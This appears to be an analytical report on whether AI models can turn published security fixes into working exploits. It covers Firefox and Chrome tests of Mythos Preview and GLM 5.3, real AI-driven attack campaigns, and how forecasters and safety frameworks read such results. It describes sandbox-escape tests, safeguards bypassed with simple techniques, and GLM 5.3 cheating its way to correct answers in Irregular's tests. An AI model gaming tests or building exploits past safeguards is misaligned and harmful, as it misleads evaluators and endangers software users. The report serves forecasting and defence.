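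Neither assumption is realistic, since most of the bugs found in OpenBSD were minor and the worst could only crash the machine. The figures also mix two operating systems, but they show why one model's results can support very different estimates of what a patch is worth. A patch saves a lot of money for an attacker who needs a rare kind of bug in a particular program, and much less for one who can use any bug they find.

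An outside test that Anthropic summarises in the Mythos Preview system card comes closer to holding the task constant. The testers asked an early version of the model to break out of sandboxes. It was very capable when the sandbox had a known vulnerability or a configuration mistake, but it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. The large apparent gap between known and unknown flaws may not be due only to information, because patching the sandbox also removes the known flaws themselves, and nobody knows whether the patched sandbox contained another flaw that the model could have used.

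Anthropic could test this directly by giving the model the version of Firefox from before the 18 fixes and counting how many of those bugs it finds and exploits without seeing the fixes. Indirect evidence suggests it would find some. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only months earlier, people knew AI bug reports mostly as plausible-looking rubbish.

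An AI model may have originally found some of the 18 bugs. Fifteen of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148, which also fixed the JavaScript engine bugs that Opus 4.6 had found without a patch. If the two sets overlap, as seems likely, that older model had already found some of the 18 bugs but could exploit almost none of them. For that model and that engine, finding a bug was easier than exploiting it, so most of the difficulty would have remained even with a patch.

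## Unreleased Firefox fixes and a failed attempt on Chrome: Epoch AI's test of GLM 5.3

In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model was given the right fix and attacked a JavaScript engine running outside the browser. An attacker in the patch gap has to find the fix among public code changes and then get through the rest of the browser's defences. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which a model had to do both.

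Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Z.ai made it available online in August 2026 but delayed the download for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The experiment used Firefox fixes from around September and October, which were almost certainly too recent for the model to have memorised.

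### Six Firefox releases in 40 days

The researchers tested GLM 5.3 on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. For each version, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes in the public code that the release did not yet include. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model then recognised which changes repaired security flaws, chose which to use and planned the attack without help.

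To succeed, GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. This is harder than ExploitBench's goal because the attack must also escape the browser's sandbox. It would not give the attacker complete control of the machine, but the files could include saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in.

The model succeeded against all six versions. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attack took 12 hours. Mozilla released a new version about once a week, so even an attack that used the full 48 hours would have been ready several days before the next update.

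Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, or about $6,000 for all six. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. Dividing that total by six gives about $17,000 per version. An attacker starting from nothing would have to repeat some of the preparation, so each version would probably cost them between $1,000 and $17,000, plus the value of their own time.

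GLM 5.3 was able to spot security fixes among ordinary changes, a task most earlier experiments skipped. This task is fairly easy for an attacker. GLM 5.3 could use any fix that suited its purpose, whereas David and Gervais's agent had to find one particular repaired function in each Ubuntu update. GLM 5.3 also had many fixes to choose from. Firefox 158 repaired 77 flaws (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026), and Firefox 159 contained 167 security patches (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Only some of these would have been in the public code when the previous version came out, but an attacker needs very few.

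The researchers presented the work to the model as a security exercise. Apart from that framing, the model's actions looked just like a real attacker's, yet no provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's own. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

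### The flaw that no patch revealed

In one attempt, GLM 5.3 found an unreleased fix for a memory bug in Firefox and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model diagnosed crashes, abandoned several approaches and added further stages to the exploit until visiting the page was enough to reach the file.

An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the sandboxed process that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox and reach the file. Ament and colleagues report that in every attack on the most recent versions, the published fix revealed only one of the two flaws. The other was unpublished, and the model rediscovered it on its own in each attempt.

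The accounts differ on how many of the six attacks this covers. Ament and colleagues refer only to "the most recent Firefox versions", while *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news summary, includes all six. The difference matters because an attack that didn't use the unpublished flaw might have relied on published fixes alone, which would be much stronger evidence that a patch can be enough to break into a complete browser.

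The combined attacks paired an N-day flaw with a zero-day flaw. Mozilla had already publicly fixed the first, although ordinary users could not yet install the fix, and it learned of the second only when Epoch AI reported it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GLM 5.3 can break into Firefox just by reading patches. It also doesn't show that the model could have done so without them, because the patch for the first flaw gave it a way into the sandboxed process.

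The test shows that the work left after a patch can include finding a zero-day, so treating discovery as finished once the patch is public would underestimate that work. For GLM 5.3, however, the whole job, including this second search, took at most two days.

The model used the unpublished flaw but may not have needed it. Firefox 158 fixed several sandbox escapes, so the public code sometimes revealed this second kind of flaw too. Once the model had found an easy escape, it had little reason to look for another among the fixes. The researchers could test whether the published fixes were enough by patching the unpublished flaw in the same old versions and rerunning the attacks.

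The recent attacks all got past the same obstacle through the same flaw, so six successes out of six are also weaker evidence than they look. If the trials were independent, a true success rate below about 60 per cent would be unlikely to produce that result. Because they shared a flaw, they show that GLM 5.3 can find this flaw dependably, but much less about how often a browser contains a flaw that the model can find.

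### The same model without a patch

Anthropic's researchers also gave GLM 5.3 a Linux version of a popular browser and let it look for flaws, without giving it a known one to start from. Within a day, it found several zero-days in the JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that, like Epoch AI's, lets a web page read files on the visitor's computer. Antipov (2026), in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*, reports that Anthropic told the browser's developer about the flaws but did not name the browser publicly.

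A day is within the 12 to 48 hours that the Firefox attacks took, so the patches did not obviously save the model any time. But this was one attack, and the two tests may not have been equally difficult. The model reached the visitor's files through flaws in the engine, so that build may have confined the engine less strictly than an ordinary browser does.

Anthropic also tested GLM 5.3 on 100 tasks from its internal search test, which gives no hint about any flaw. GLM 5.3 redirected the program's execution in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, never did so. GLM 5.3 can evidently do some zero-day work without a patch, so it is harder to tell how much the Firefox patches helped. A direct test would be to give it the same Firefox version with and without the public code changes.

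### What the fix in Firefox 159 changed

Mozilla released a fix for the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so attackers now need another way out of the sandboxed process in an updated browser. The researchers think the fix makes similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", according to their full report, as quoted by KIberblick. It is not known whether GLM 5.3 could still succeed against version 159.0. Testing this would help show whether the six successes depended on one particular flaw or whether the model can usually find another.

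For people who stayed on version 158, however, the repair turned the second flaw into an N-day as well, because an attacker can now study its fix in the public code. The same chain that required original research in October could later consist entirely of patched flaws.

### About $100,000 and no exploit for Chrome

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on compute. The whole Firefox effort also cost more than $100,000. The $1,000 figure for Firefox covers only one successful attack after the preparation was complete, so comparing it with the Chrome total doesn't show that Chrome is at least a hundred times as expensive to attack.

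Ament and colleagues warn that the failed attempt on Chrome is not strong evidence that such attacks would fail with better prompts or a stronger open-weight model. They also do not treat it as proof that Chrome is safer than Firefox.

One possible reason is that GLM 5.3 was not good enough, though it clearly has some skill with V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), against 56 (14 per cent) for Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined exploits for a known Chrome flaw and another known flaw into a reliable chain. According to Antipov, this took eight hours and about 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

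In both tests, however, people had chosen the bugs. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on newer V8 flaws was 39 per cent of its ExploitBench level. If GLM 5.3's rate fell by the same proportion, the model would exploit a new flaw in about one attempt in 20, and would still have to escape Chrome's outer sandbox. This estimate is rough, because GLM 5.3 might do better with longer attempts than ExploitBench allows. But it shows how a model can perform well on V8 tests and still fail against the whole browser.

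Chrome's defences are another plausible reason for the failure. An attacker usually has to get past V8's inner sandbox as well as the outer one, whereas two flaws can be enough in Firefox. But in April, Carlini and colleagues reported exploits for every major browser, built with Mythos Preview, a model whose V8 results are only slightly better than GLM 5.3's. So Chrome's defences don't stop every current AI model, even if they stopped GLM 5.3.

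Release practice may also have mattered, because a browser that ships its fixes sooner leaves fewer unreleased ones for an attacker to read. Both browsers now issue weekly updates, so the basic timetable does not explain the difference, but the time that serious fixes spend in public code before they ship might explain it. In the last week of October, Google fixed 52 flaws in a Chrome update while Mozilla fixed 167 in Firefox 159, which could suggest that Firefox gave attackers more material.

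However, the counts can't be compared fairly. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now lists each memory flaw it finds internally in a separate advisory, where it used to group them, and that companies don't have to list such flaws at all.

The effect of the prompts and test environment is harder to judge from outside. Most of the Firefox money was spent on work other than the six successful attacks, so the researchers may have learned a good deal about that browser before those attacks began. They may not have found an equally good set-up for Chrome. Luck is also a serious possibility. If Firefox had not contained one flaw that GLM 5.3 could find repeatedly, the model might have failed against recent versions of Firefox as well.

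The attempt on Chrome did not fail because of a much smaller budget, since total spending was similar for the two browsers, or because GLM 5.3 was completely unable to exploit V8. It may have failed because of stronger defences, a shortage of useful fixes, weaker prompts or the lack of an easy second flaw, but these results do not show which.

Knowing where the Chrome attacks stopped would help explain why they failed. If GLM 5.3 took control of V8 but got no further, the outer sandbox probably stopped it. If it never took control of V8, the cause could be the inner sandbox, the available patches or the model's skill.

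### Stronger open models

Ament and colleagues suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, due for open release in early November, might do better than GLM 5.3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that Kimi was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM 5.3 was at the level proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability. The two estimates use different tests, so the difference between them does not measure how much better Kimi would be at attacking browsers.

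As of early December, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Chrome test with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that model succeeded with the same prompts on the same version of Chrome, it would suggest that GLM 5.3 failed mainly because of its limited ability. Another failure would be harder to interpret, since the defences, fixes and prompts would all be unchanged.

### How Mozilla and Google have responded

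*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla had also found signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some of the fixes for bugs that stronger models had discovered. Mozilla has halved the time between major releases, moved to weekly updates, and gone back to keeping the tests for security fixes secret until the update ships.

The Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley has also described a plan to publish fixes for different layers of defence at different times. An attacker might then learn from public code how to take over the process that displays web pages, but not how to escape from it. Epoch AI's researchers likewise advise against publishing fixes together when an attacker could chain the flaws. Mozilla has not announced when it will start staggering fixes, and does not want the new timetable to slow down repairs.

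Staggering the fixes would make it harder to build a chain entirely from patches. It would not have stopped the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, because GLM 5.3 found the second flaw without a patch. Against a model that can find flaws this way, staggering helps only if such flaws are rare or hard to find.

Mozilla is trying to make them rare. It has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to search Firefox for flaws since February, and has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. When it looks for sandbox escapes, Mozilla lets the model alter the code that runs inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken over that process. The model can then search for the second flaw without exploiting a first one. Mozilla reports that some of Firefox's defences held up against these searches. But the flaw that GLM 5.3 kept finding remained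 after months of searching with stronger models.

Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the failed Chrome attacks. It is trialling two security updates a week, an average of three and a half days apart, which is still longer than any of the Firefox attacks took. Faster releases can only partly close the gap, because browsers need several days of testing before a release and users do not always install updates immediately.

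## Attacks in 2026 that were built from published fixes

Epoch AI's Firefox attacks were experiments against one of the best-defended programs in common use. Criminals can pick easier software, and in the second half of 2026 security companies caught some of them using AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws. In the cases with the clearest evidence, the attackers targeted web applications and office servers, where building an exploit from a patch takes much less work than it does for a browser.

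### exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from basic prompts to autonomous systems of several AI agents. Google found one such system, called exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) explains that the system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it without waiting for approval.

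Web applications suit this method. Many are distributed as readable source code, so the system often doesn't have to interpret a compiled program. The announcement also identifies an update as containing a security fix, so the system avoids much of the sorting that GLM 5.3 had to do with Firefox's public code.

It is less clear what exploit_agent achieved. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes Google as saying that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. Stolen data on the server suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and planting webshells, small programs that let an attacker send commands to a website's server. Some of the stolen data may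 therefore have come from weak passwords, and Otto's account does not link any of it to a particular exploit.

Otto also describes the whole intrusion as running without a human, which goes further than Google's statement about discovery and exploitation. Somebody had to set the system up and supply the keys for its AI models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a Russian comment in the system's settings labels these keys as for an "exploit_agent pilot". That suggests the operation was still in a trial phase. Another script on the server removed webshells left by rival attackers, so the operator evidently expected to find sites that others had already broken into.

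Google thinks attackers may get more from using language models on N-days than from hunting for zero-days, because a patched flaw leaves a limited amount of material to study. The model reads a few changed files instead of a whole application. This is a good argument that an N-day exploit takes less work to build, but the exploit is also less useful to an attacker, because it works only on sites that have not updated.

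Attackers still use zero-days. Google counted 22 exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is a small sample, and the count does not show how many of the attackers used AI.

### PaperCut, four days after disclosure

PaperCut makes software that organisations, many of them schools, use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 the company disclosed two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. GreyNoise records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors. Its *Agents Gone Wild* describes how, on 31 August, another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to develop exploits for both flaws and tested them in a private lab containing the vulnerable software and a server that manages Windows accounts. At the same time, the attacker used an internet scanning service to compile lists of targets.

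Once the attack worked in the lab, the attacker used hundreds of AI agents to attack real organisations. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to GreyNoise's timings, reported in The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026), the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in just under four hours. When the full campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted 440 compromised installations, belonging to 395 organisations it could identify, in 48 countries.

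Building the exploit must have taken less than the four hours, since the attacker also set up the lab in that time. But the attacker may have had more than the patch to go on, so the figure is not a clean measure of the work left after a patch. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, an analysis by the security company Hunt.io, notes that two other companies, Rapid7 and Huntress, had documented the attack early. An attacker who read their accounts would have learned how the attack combined the two flaws. The attacker was also not new to this work, since GreyNoise had seen the same internet address probing other companies' products since early July.

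The four days between disclosure and attack are even weaker evidence of difficulty because, as with older records of time to exploit, this attacker may not have been working on the flaws for some of that time. Riley reports that Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Huntress was also tracking real attacks, so it too may have had more to work from than the patch.

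Hunt.io recovered files the attacker had left publicly accessible, and they show a messier operation than one would guess from the 26 seconds. The logs record 2,165 attempts, many of them automatic retries, but only five confirmed interactive sessions, in which the attacker can type commands over a live connection. An attacker can run code on a server without such a session, so this is consistent with GreyNoise's count of 440. The files also list 1,005 machines the attacker had scouted. If all 440 came from that list, the attacker broke into about 44 per cent of it. Some of the others had presumably been patched.

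The files also contained another way to run code on PaperCut servers, which relied on weak access settings rather than the two patched flaws. The attacker tested it separately. It is unclear whether an AI agent discovered this method or a person supplied it.

### PHP and the exploits that did not work

The maintainers of PHP, a programming language for building websites, released fixes for two flaws on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. Markovic says defenders now have to deal with a flood of such exploits.

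The failed exploits are poor evidence that a lot of work remained after the patch, because a model can write a plausible exploit in minutes and its user can publish it without ever running it. Hundreds of untested scripts don't show how long a careful attacker would need. The PaperCut attacker, for example, had a lab in which to find out what failed and fix it. A single working exploit is also enough for a mass attack if its owner shares it.

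The likely reason so many of the exploits failed also depends on the type of flaw. Most flaws in websites written in PHP are injection or logic flaws, but PHP itself is largely written in C, so it can have memory corruption bugs. An exploit for such a bug may have to work despite randomised addresses and on many different builds of PHP, which would help to explain the failures. If the two flaws were injection flaws, careless use of AI would be the likelier explanation.

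### The stages the attackers could skip

The stages of the photo album example make the three cases easier to compare.

| Stage | exploit_agent's web applications | PaperCut | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The patch removes it | The disclosure removes it | The patch removes it |
| Root cause | AI infers it from the changed code | The patch and other companies' reports reveal it | The patch gives a strong hint |
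| Proof-of-concept crash | Usually absent; a test request does the same job | Absent; a test request does the same job | Depends on the type of flaw |
| Heap shaping, primitives and mitigation bypass | Usually absent | Absent | Needed only if the flaw corrupts memory |
| Chaining | Often absent | Two flaws, disclosed together | Depends on what each flaw gives the attacker |
| Reliability | Usually little work | The attacker tests in a private lab | Most published exploits fail completely |

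PaperCut is the clearest example of a patch that reveals nearly everything an attacker needs. The two PaperCut products that organisations run on their own machines are written in Java, which normally prevents the kind of overflow found in the photo album. One flaw let a stranger reach a part of the program reserved for administrators, and the other made the program load code it should have refused. Neither required the attacker to corrupt memory, so the attacker could skip the stages that took Beer six months on the iPhone.

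The attacker also had no sandbox to escape. GreyNoise notes that these products run with SYSTEM privileges by default on Windows, the same level of control that Mythos Preview needed a kernel exploit to reach in Anthropic's test. The attacker had to chain two flaws, but PaperCut disclosed both on the same day. In Epoch AI's attacks on recent versions of Firefox, by contrast, the public fixes revealed only one of the two flaws the model used.

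Most of the PaperCut attacker's remaining work was work that laboratory tests leave out, such as finding vulnerable machines, attacking them in large numbers and spreading through each victim's network. AI agents sped this up too. At one American high school, they went from the first break-in to control of the organisation's whole Windows network in seven minutes. For software like this, attackers can build the exploit and carry out the campaign quickly, so defenders have little time after a disclosure.

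Even without a patch, flaws of this kind may take little work to exploit once an attacker has found them. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announces the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services make after a password, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. The attacker had planned to use it widely. The Next Web says that Google stopped the attack, but Google says only that it may have prevented it. Bypassing a login check normally involves no heap shaping or primitives, so most of the work would have been in finding the flaw. Google credits AI with helping to develop the exploit, which does not necessarily mean that AI found the flaw.

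### Browsers, phones and kernels

None of these cases shows AI turning a patch into a chain of memory corruption exploits against a hardened target such as a browser or a phone. exploit_agent worked on web applications, the PaperCut attack used no memory corruption, and the two-factor bypass did not start from a patch. The PHP flaws might come closest if they corrupt memory, but most exploits that appeared for them did not work.

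Other AI tools criminals use also seem to exploit the easier vulnerabilities. Markovic reports that attackers have adopted several openly available systems for automated security testing, which can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics based on the results. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other fields. Google says the intrusions still rely on the same methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched systems, but that their speed and scale are new.

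Criminals may already be able to build the harder kind of exploit. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, and a well-funded group could afford to repeat what Epoch AI's researchers did with it against Firefox. But many criminals have no use for a browser exploit, since an attacker who wants to get into hundreds of organisations at once can do so in an afternoon through a print server.

Simple attacks are also more likely to be discovered. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and the PaperCut attacker left whole directories open to the public. Google says such systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A group that used AI to build a browser exploit and used it against only a few people would leave far less evidence. Even if investigators recovered the exploit, they might not be able to tell whether a person or a model had written it. The operators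 caught so far were careless, noisy or both, so their targets are a poor guide to what more careful attackers are doing.

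## What success or failure on patched bugs lets a forecaster conclude

The attacks that investigators have caught may fall far short of what current models would let criminals do. Forecasters judge the models' abilities mainly from tests on patched bugs, because researchers can score these tests automatically and rerun them on every new model. There are two arguments for extending the results to zero-days. The argument from failure is that a model that can't exploit a bug when given the patch would also fail without it. The argument from success is that a model that regularly exploits patched bugs will soon produce zero-day exploits, because the only step left is finding the bug.

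A model that fails to exploit a bug when given the patch would almost certainly fail to exploit the same bug without it, because it would have to find the bug as well as build the exploit. But forecasters usually want to know whether a model could exploit at least one unknown bug in a program, which may be easier than exploiting one that a tester has chosen.

### Why a model that fails with the patch might still produce zero-days

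An attacker hunting for zero-days can drop an unpromising bug and look for a better one. In ExploitGym, where only exploits of the assigned bug count as official successes, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks and captured the secret through a different bug in another 69. Switching bugs helped a weaker model proportionally more. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 captured the secret in 36 tasks but exploited the assigned bug in only 15 of them.

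Some of the assigned bugs are also impossible to exploit. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they think 60 to 70 per cent of the benchmark's 898 bugs allow an attacker to run code with the defences off. At the midpoint of that estimate, about 314 bugs would be impossible to exploit, so about 42 per cent of Mythos Preview's 741 failures would not be evidence about the model's ability.

Knowing the patch can occasionally make a bug harder to exploit. One Linux fix, for example, led Pu and colleagues' agents to attack the wrong object. Someone who found the same bug through a crash would probably have started from the memory that was actually damaged. Pu and colleagues describe only one case this clear, so misleading patches are unlikely to explain many failures.

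A more common difference is that a fuzzer produces a crashing input when it finds a bug, whereas someone who has only the patch must build one. A model that gets stuck at this step on patched bugs might do better on new ones that a fuzzer has found. But someone must then sort through the fuzzer's crashes, most of which don't lead to a confirmed vulnerability. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, citing the CyberGym paper, reports that 759 raw crashes yielded nine confirmed zero-days after people sorted through them.

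A failed attempt may also just have been too short. When Z.ai announced GLM 5.3, it published results from a timed test of exploit development. Baptista and Chen report that GLM 5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, a gain of 24 per cent, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247, a gain of 36 per cent. The older Opus 4.6 gained only one exploit from the same extra time in ExploitGym. If a model was still producing exploits when time ran out, its remaining failures are weak evidence that it could not exploit those bugs, but if it had stopped producing them hours earlier, more time would probably not have helped.

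The extra effort can cost little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes tests that produced more than 40 working exploits, most of them in under an hour and for around $30. The hardest, which got past address randomisation and a sandbox, took just over three hours and cost roughly $50. A tester with a one-hour limit would have recorded it as a failure. But a large budget doesn't guarantee success, since Epoch AI's researchers spent about $100,000 on Chrome without getting an exploit.

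### Why success with the patch might not lead to zero-days

The ability to exploit bugs is of little use to a model that cannot find any. Mythos Preview searched curl, a widely used data-transfer program, and turned up one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, according to Epoch AI. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, so there may have been few bugs left to find. A forecaster could not have predicted so few findings from the model's record on patched bugs.

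A model can also succeed by remembering a published solution. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They used 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the training data of every tested model ended. Each model had to find the flaw in a contract and steal the contract's funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with up to eight attempts at each, and took $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million.

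This is good evidence that the model can both find and exploit flaws it has never read about. But smart contracts are much smaller than browsers, and exploiting them doesn't require shaping a heap or getting around address randomisation. The test also used only contracts that real thieves had already robbed, so each one was certain to contain a flaw worth money, while someone searching for a zero-day can't be sure there is one to find.

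Models sometimes get the right answer by breaking the rules. GLM 5.3 did this in tests by the security company Irregular, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Those tests were separate from Irregular's simulated attacks, where GLM 5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The cheating therefore does not cast direct doubt on the three successes, but somebody should read the transcripts, as Lee did for ExploitBench, before treating an automatic score as a measure of skill.

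A model's success rate can depend as much on how the testers chose the bugs as on the model itself. With V8's defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of ExploitBench's hand-picked bugs but only 9 per cent of ExploitGym's unfiltered ones. A model searching on its own finds a mixture of useful and useless bugs, so its success rate would probably be closer to the lower figure.

Tests that switch off the defences also make success look closer to a real attack than it is. ExploitGym estimates that 65 per cent of the bugs are exploitable, or about 584. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited one in 3.7 of them (157) with the defences off. Switching the defences on reduced its exploits by a further factor of 3.5. Building the exploit and beating the defences were therefore about equally large obstacles for this model. Some of the 584 bugs may be impossible to exploit with the defences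 on, in which case part of the second reduction does not reflect the model's ability.

### The chance of at least one exploit

A simple formula connects a test result with the question a forecaster cares about. Let $p$ be the chance that a model exploits any one bug, and let $k$ be the number of suitable bugs that the attacker has found. The chance of failing on all of them is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one exploit is

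$$P = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 patched bugs. If $p$ is 8/18, an attacker with three similar bugs has a chance of

$$1-\left(\tfrac{10}{18}\right)^3 \approx 0.83,$$

or 83 per cent. Eighteen bugs are not many, however. The 95 per cent confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 22 to 69 per cent, which means the chance with three bugs could be anywhere from 52 to 97 per cent.

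On Windows, Opus 4.8 exploited none of 21 patched flaws. A score of zero does not mean that $p$ is zero, because a model with a low success rate could easily fail 21 times in a row. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this would happen only one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^{21}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.13.$$

At that rate, an attacker with 20 similar bugs would have a 94 per cent chance of exploiting at least one. This is the highest figure consistent with the test at that level of confidence, and the true chance could be far lower or even zero.

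| Chance of exploiting each bug | One bug | Three bugs | Twenty bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 13% (upper bound after 0 of 21) | 13% | 35% | 94% |
| 44% (8 of 18) | 44% | 83% | over 99.9% |

More generally, if a model has failed on all $n$ bugs in a test, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance of exploiting at least one of $k$ new bugs is $1-0.05^{k/n}$. To get this below 10 per cent for 20 new bugs, a tester would need to see the model fail on all of 569 bugs. Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows covered 39 bugs in total. ExploitGym has enough bugs, but even GLM-5.1, the weakest model in its results, exploited four of them.

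The formula treats success on each bug as independent of success on the others. If one obstacle, such as a particular defence, determines the result for every bug, the model exploits either all of them or none. Its chance of exploiting at least one of three bugs is then 44 per cent, the same as for a single bug. In most real cases the chance probably lies between 44 per cent and the 83 per cent that independence gives.

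Opus 4.8's failures on Windows seem to have had a common cause. In several attempts, the model built powerful primitives but could not combine them to take control. Given another 20 bugs, it would probably have got stuck at the same point on many of them, so 94 per cent is likely to be much too high. A better model can overcome a shared obstacle on many bugs at once, so a run of zeros is a poor guide to how the next model will perform, even if it describes the current one accurately.

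The formula also assumes that the new bugs are as useful as the ones in the test, so $k$ should count only suitable bugs. If each one had a 1 per cent chance of yielding an exploit, CyberGym's 759 raw crashes would make at least one exploit almost certain, but the nine confirmed zero-days would give a chance of only about 9 per cent.

Search ability affects the chance of an exploit through $k$. If a program contains $N$ suitable bugs and the model finds each with probability $f$, the chance of at least one exploit becomes $1-(1-fp)^N$. With $N = 20$ and the 44 per cent exploit rate as $p$, a model that finds 5 per cent of the bugs has a 36 per cent chance of at least one zero-day exploit, while one that finds half of them has a 99 per cent chance. The two models would get the same score on a test that supplied the patches.

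An attack that needs a chain of exploits succeeds only if every link does, so the chances multiply:

$$P_{\text{chain}}=\prod_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^{k_i}\right].$$

If a chain has three links, each with an exploit rate of 44 per cent, the chance of exploiting the whole chain is 9 per cent when the attacker has one bug for each link and 57 per cent when the attacker has three for each. If any link has no suitable bug, the chance is zero however good the model is at the others. The failed attempt on Chrome may have failed for this reason, though nobody has published where the attacks stopped. Multiplying the links' chances together assumes that they are independent, which makes the result too low if a model that can exploit one link is more likely than average to exploit the rest.

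### Zero-day thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies face the same inference problem when they decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of cyber ability. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical one.

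A test on patched bugs covers only part of the zero-day definition of Critical. ExploitBench, for example, does not test whether a model can find the bugs, and it covers one JavaScript engine, while the definition refers to "many" systems. A perfect score therefore cannot show that a model is Critical. Repeated failure would be evidence that the model is not Critical if the test was large, the budget was generous and the bugs were exploitable.

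OpenAI partly fills the gap by testing models on old bugs without telling them what the bugs are. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's system cards report results on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 web applications, and the model gets neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. The model has to search for the flaw, though it might remember it because the flaws are public. Web application exploits also usually don't need the stages that make a browser or kernel difficult to exploit. A low score is therefore informative about the model's ability to find website flaws, but a forecaster can't tell from a high score whether it could exploit hardened systems.

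In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. This approach fits the arithmetic above, since a small test can rarely rule out an ability that needs to succeed only once. The drawback is that "High" can then mean either that a model has the ability or that nobody could rule it out.

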